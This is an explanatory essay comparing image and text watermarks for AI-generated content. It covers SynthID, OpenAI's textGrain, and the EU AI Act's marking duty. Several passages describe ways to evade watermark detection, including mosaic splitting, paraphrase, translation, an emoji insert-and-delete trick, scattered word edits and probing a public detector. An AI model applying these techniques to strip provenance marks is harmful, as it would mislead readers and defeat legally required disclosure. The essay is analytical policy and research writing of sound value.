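Owners also had to find the copies. One system of the time paired a watermark with a web crawler, a program that downloads pictures from websites and checks each for the mark. A website could evade the crawler by storing a picture as many small rectangles, which the visitor's browser displayed edge to edge. The visitor saw the same pixels as before, but the crawler downloaded the rectangles separately, and each was too small for the detector to find the mark. Petitcolas and colleagues demonstrated this "mosaic attack" on a 350-by-280-pixel picture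 marked with PictureMarc. By the square-root rule for detection scores, a picture that scores 12 would break into 16 pieces that score about 3 each, even if the detector aligned every piece perfectly.

The mark was still complete on the visitor's screen. Petitcolas and Anderson note that a crawler could recover it by displaying each page as a browser does and examining the result, though this would take much more computation. They thought it a more serious obstacle that many pirated pictures were sold through small services. The crawler would have had to buy each picture by credit card before checking it, and a program that reliably bought pictures would have become a target.

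The nearest text equivalent of the mosaic attack is a marked essay that someone posts in short instalments, or mixes with human writing a few sentences at a time. Every marked word survives, but a detector that checks each piece separately has too few words to count. In both media, the remedy is to collect the pieces and test them together. Neither paper reports how many pirates used the mosaic attack, so we know the system had this gap, but not how often anyone exploited it.

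### SynthID in pictures and in text

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for generated media. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images. One neural network adds the mark to the finished image, and another looks for it without access to the original. Google announced the system in August 2023 and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. That total doesn't show how many of the marks survived later changes to the images.

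SynthID's designers want the watermark to survive everyday changes: compression, simple geometric changes and image effects. They chose the severity of each change in testing by hand, up to roughly the point where a viewer would notice heavy tampering or the content would change. They promise much less against deliberate removal. They consider perfect security impossible and try to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive. In their published comparison, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, SynthID was both less visible and more robust than the other watermarks they tested. The comparison used SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, not the version that marks pictures on Google's own services.

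The text version appeared in *Nature* in 2024. In *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text*, Schneier (2024) thought it looked "pretty good" because it could be detected in as few as 200 tokens. One of his readers asked whether it differed at all from the digital watermarking that failed in the 1990s.

Unlike the green-list design, Google's text watermark doesn't push the model towards particular words overall. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the key and a few preceding words supply the randomness used to choose each word. Anthropic's models now use a version of this watermark. The paper also reports that Google tested the effect on quality by watermarking answers for part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and comparing users' ratings, which showed no statistically significant difference. Deployment is well suited to measuring effects on quality, because users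 rate the answers they read, but not to measuring removal, which users don't report.

The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* describes text as the hardest of Claude's formats to mark reliably, and SynthID's image marks as built to survive screenshots, resizing and compression. Anthropic's support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists conditions in which its text mark may be undetectable. The table compares these statements, which are design aims and warnings and don't include detection rates.

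| Change | SynthID in images | The SynthID-based mark in Claude's text |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Designed to survive screenshots | Survives copying and pasting |
| Compression and resizing | Designed to survive | No equivalent |
| Taking a small part | Simple geometric changes are among the design aims | A very short passage may be undetectable |
| Light editing | Image effects are among the design aims | Probably leaves some of the mark |
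| Thorough rewriting or deliberate removal | Perfect security is impossible | Replacing every word removes the mark |
| Translation | No equivalent | May make the mark undetectable |

The companies expect image watermarks to survive most edits that aren't meant to remove them. Text watermarks are much less safe from such edits, because paraphrase and translation are ordinary uses of text as well as effective attacks.

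Watermarks can also fail without any editing. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not reliably mark their text when a customer changes the settings that control how the model chooses each token, such as temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less common. As with PictureMarc's passwords, the fault is in the system around the watermark, so testing with paraphrased text would not reveal it.

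### Why OpenAI held its text watermark back

In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson traces SynthID's text method back to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes an early account of that work, which expressed hope that future GPT models would include the scheme but conceded that another AI could defeat it by paraphrasing. The same account described pixel-level image watermarks as too easy to remove and proposed marking a picture's concept instead.

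OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year by August 2024, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. The company was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text.

OpenAI gave its reasons that month in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the watermark highly accurate and effective against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but less robust against translation, rewording by another generative model, or a version of Riley Goodside's insert-and-delete emoji trick. It said bad actors could use such methods to make circumvention "trivial". OpenAI apparently used "paraphrasing" to mean small local changes. In most of the tests that researchers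 call paraphrase, a second model rewrites the whole text, which OpenAI listed as a weakness.

In the update, OpenAI also gave reasons other than fragility. It feared that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in English as a second language. Even a low false positive rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text. The company had also prioritised images and audio, which it thought posed greater risks at the time. The update doesn't rank these reasons or mention that users might have switched to other services.

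### The release of textGrain

OpenAI began adding a new watermark, textGrain, to text in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's test results. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector flagged about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 per cent of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. Detection fell to 17 per cent when a quarter of the words were changed.

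These numbers can be roughly compared with those for images if we assume that scores for watermarked text are normally distributed with the same spread as scores for unmarked text. The average z-score is then about 3.2 at 200 tokens and 4.0 at 400. Google compared image watermarks at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the text detector would flag about 53 per cent of unedited 200-token passages and 81 per cent of unedited 400-token passages.

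The fall to 17 per cent is about what one would expect if the mark depends on neighbouring words. With a context width of 2, randomly changing a quarter of the tokens leaves 42 per cent of the evidence, and the detection rate for 200-token passages would drop to about 16 per cent. If the detector could still match every unchanged token with its original context, 75 per cent of the evidence would remain and the rate would be about 52 per cent. On these assumptions about width and length, losing that match (lost synchronisation) accounts for more than half of the fall in the score. Scattered edits to a marked text may therefore be closer than a full paraphrase to what StirMark does to a picture.

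TextGrain also gives up some detectability to keep the model's output varied. In Aaronson's scheme, the key completely determines the next token, so a model tends to answer the same prompt in the same words every time. TextGrain sorts the vocabulary into blocks, gives the blocks secret scores and favours the high-scoring ones, but limits this preference to preserve part of the ordinary randomness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculate the loss of detectability in theory. They suppose that in a text of n tokens, a share n⁻ᵖ of positions still carries the mark after editing, and that the model picks a token other than its most likely one with a probability of about n⁻ᑫ. As texts grow longer, a detector can find Aaronson's mark when 2p + q is below 1, but can find textGrain in its basic form only when p + q is below ½.

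In fairly predictable text, where the most likely token comes up 90 per cent of the time, q is ¼. At 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, textGrain needs about 10 per cent of its positions to survive, compared with about 3 per cent for Aaronson's scheme. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a toy watermark that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the loss comes from textGrain's design, not from preserving randomness itself. OpenAI says that in its own comparisons textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches, including SynthID's text version. Both findings could be right, because the theory concerns very long texts in which little of the mark remains.

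### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that synthetic "audio, image, video or text content" is marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificial, in the wording quoted by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The requirement is the same for all four media. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. A code of practice describes how to comply. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* notes that the code is voluntary but the duties in Article 50 are binding.

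Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that the rules require providers to make generated text detectable "with the exception of very short text". This exception accounts for the limit on length but not for rewording. According to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*, under the first draft of the code providers would use several layers of marking instead of a single technique, and could use alternative approaches for text and for formats that can't hold metadata. Its examples of changes that a mark should survive were compression and re-encoding, which can damage marks in media files but leave an essay's words, and so its watermark, intact.

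A study of text marking for the European Commission (2026) assessed techniques on five criteria, including robustness, which it defined as a technique's maturity and resilience to editing. It judged existing techniques promising. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) is more cautious, calling text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

A company can also satisfy the marking duty without helping readers much. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) objects that someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat still learns nothing from the mark. On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reported that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether text came from their tools. Aaronson told Byrne he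 was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

### Do operators treat the two media as equally fragile?

OpenAI has deployed watermarks more widely for images than for text. In May 2026, before the European duty applied, it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and opened a preview of a public checking tool (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Its text watermark is on by default only for eligible users in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can switch it on, and only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the text detector.

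OpenAI marks text in Europe because of the law. Its reasons for not doing so elsewhere probably include users' reactions, and it says that starting in one region gives it room to learn from real use. Fragility can't explain the regional limit, since a text watermark is as easy to remove in Europe as anywhere else. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, but only because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region, so the wider use isn't a sign of greater confidence in the watermark.

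The restrictions on the text detector have more to do with its errors. OpenAI cites the risks of missed watermarks and false positives, and says text needed its own treatment because people can easily rewrite, translate or edit it. A public detector also lets an attacker make small changes to an item until the detector no longer finds the mark, as Petitcolas and colleagues described in 1998. The same risk applies to pictures, but OpenAI made its picture checker public. When the checker finds nothing, its result is inconclusive about where the picture came from.

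However, restricted access to a detector is on its own weak evidence that a mark is fragile. Google still limited its image verification service to trusted testers in October 2025. Anthropic offers the public a free checker for the signed metadata it attaches to pictures Claude makes, while its text detector remains in private preview. Yet the metadata is easier to lose, since a screenshot removes it and the text mark survives copying and pasting.

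Users have reacted more strongly to text watermarks than to image watermarks. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reports that many people were upset by Claude's watermark, even though Google already appeared to be marking Gemini's text in much the same way. CREATe reports that soon after the announcement, a developer released a tool that he says removes the watermark. The release shows that somebody wanted such a tool, but the developer's claim doesn't establish how well it works.

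People also use these models to improve their own writing, and a mark can't show whether the model wrote a text or only improved it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that Claude's mark may show up in human writing that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Act exempts proofreading. Anthropic replies that a light proofread changes so few words that the detector may find nothing. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a person who writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude put it into English gets a fully marked text. If Claude writes the essay and a different, unmarked model translates it, the result may have no detectable mark.
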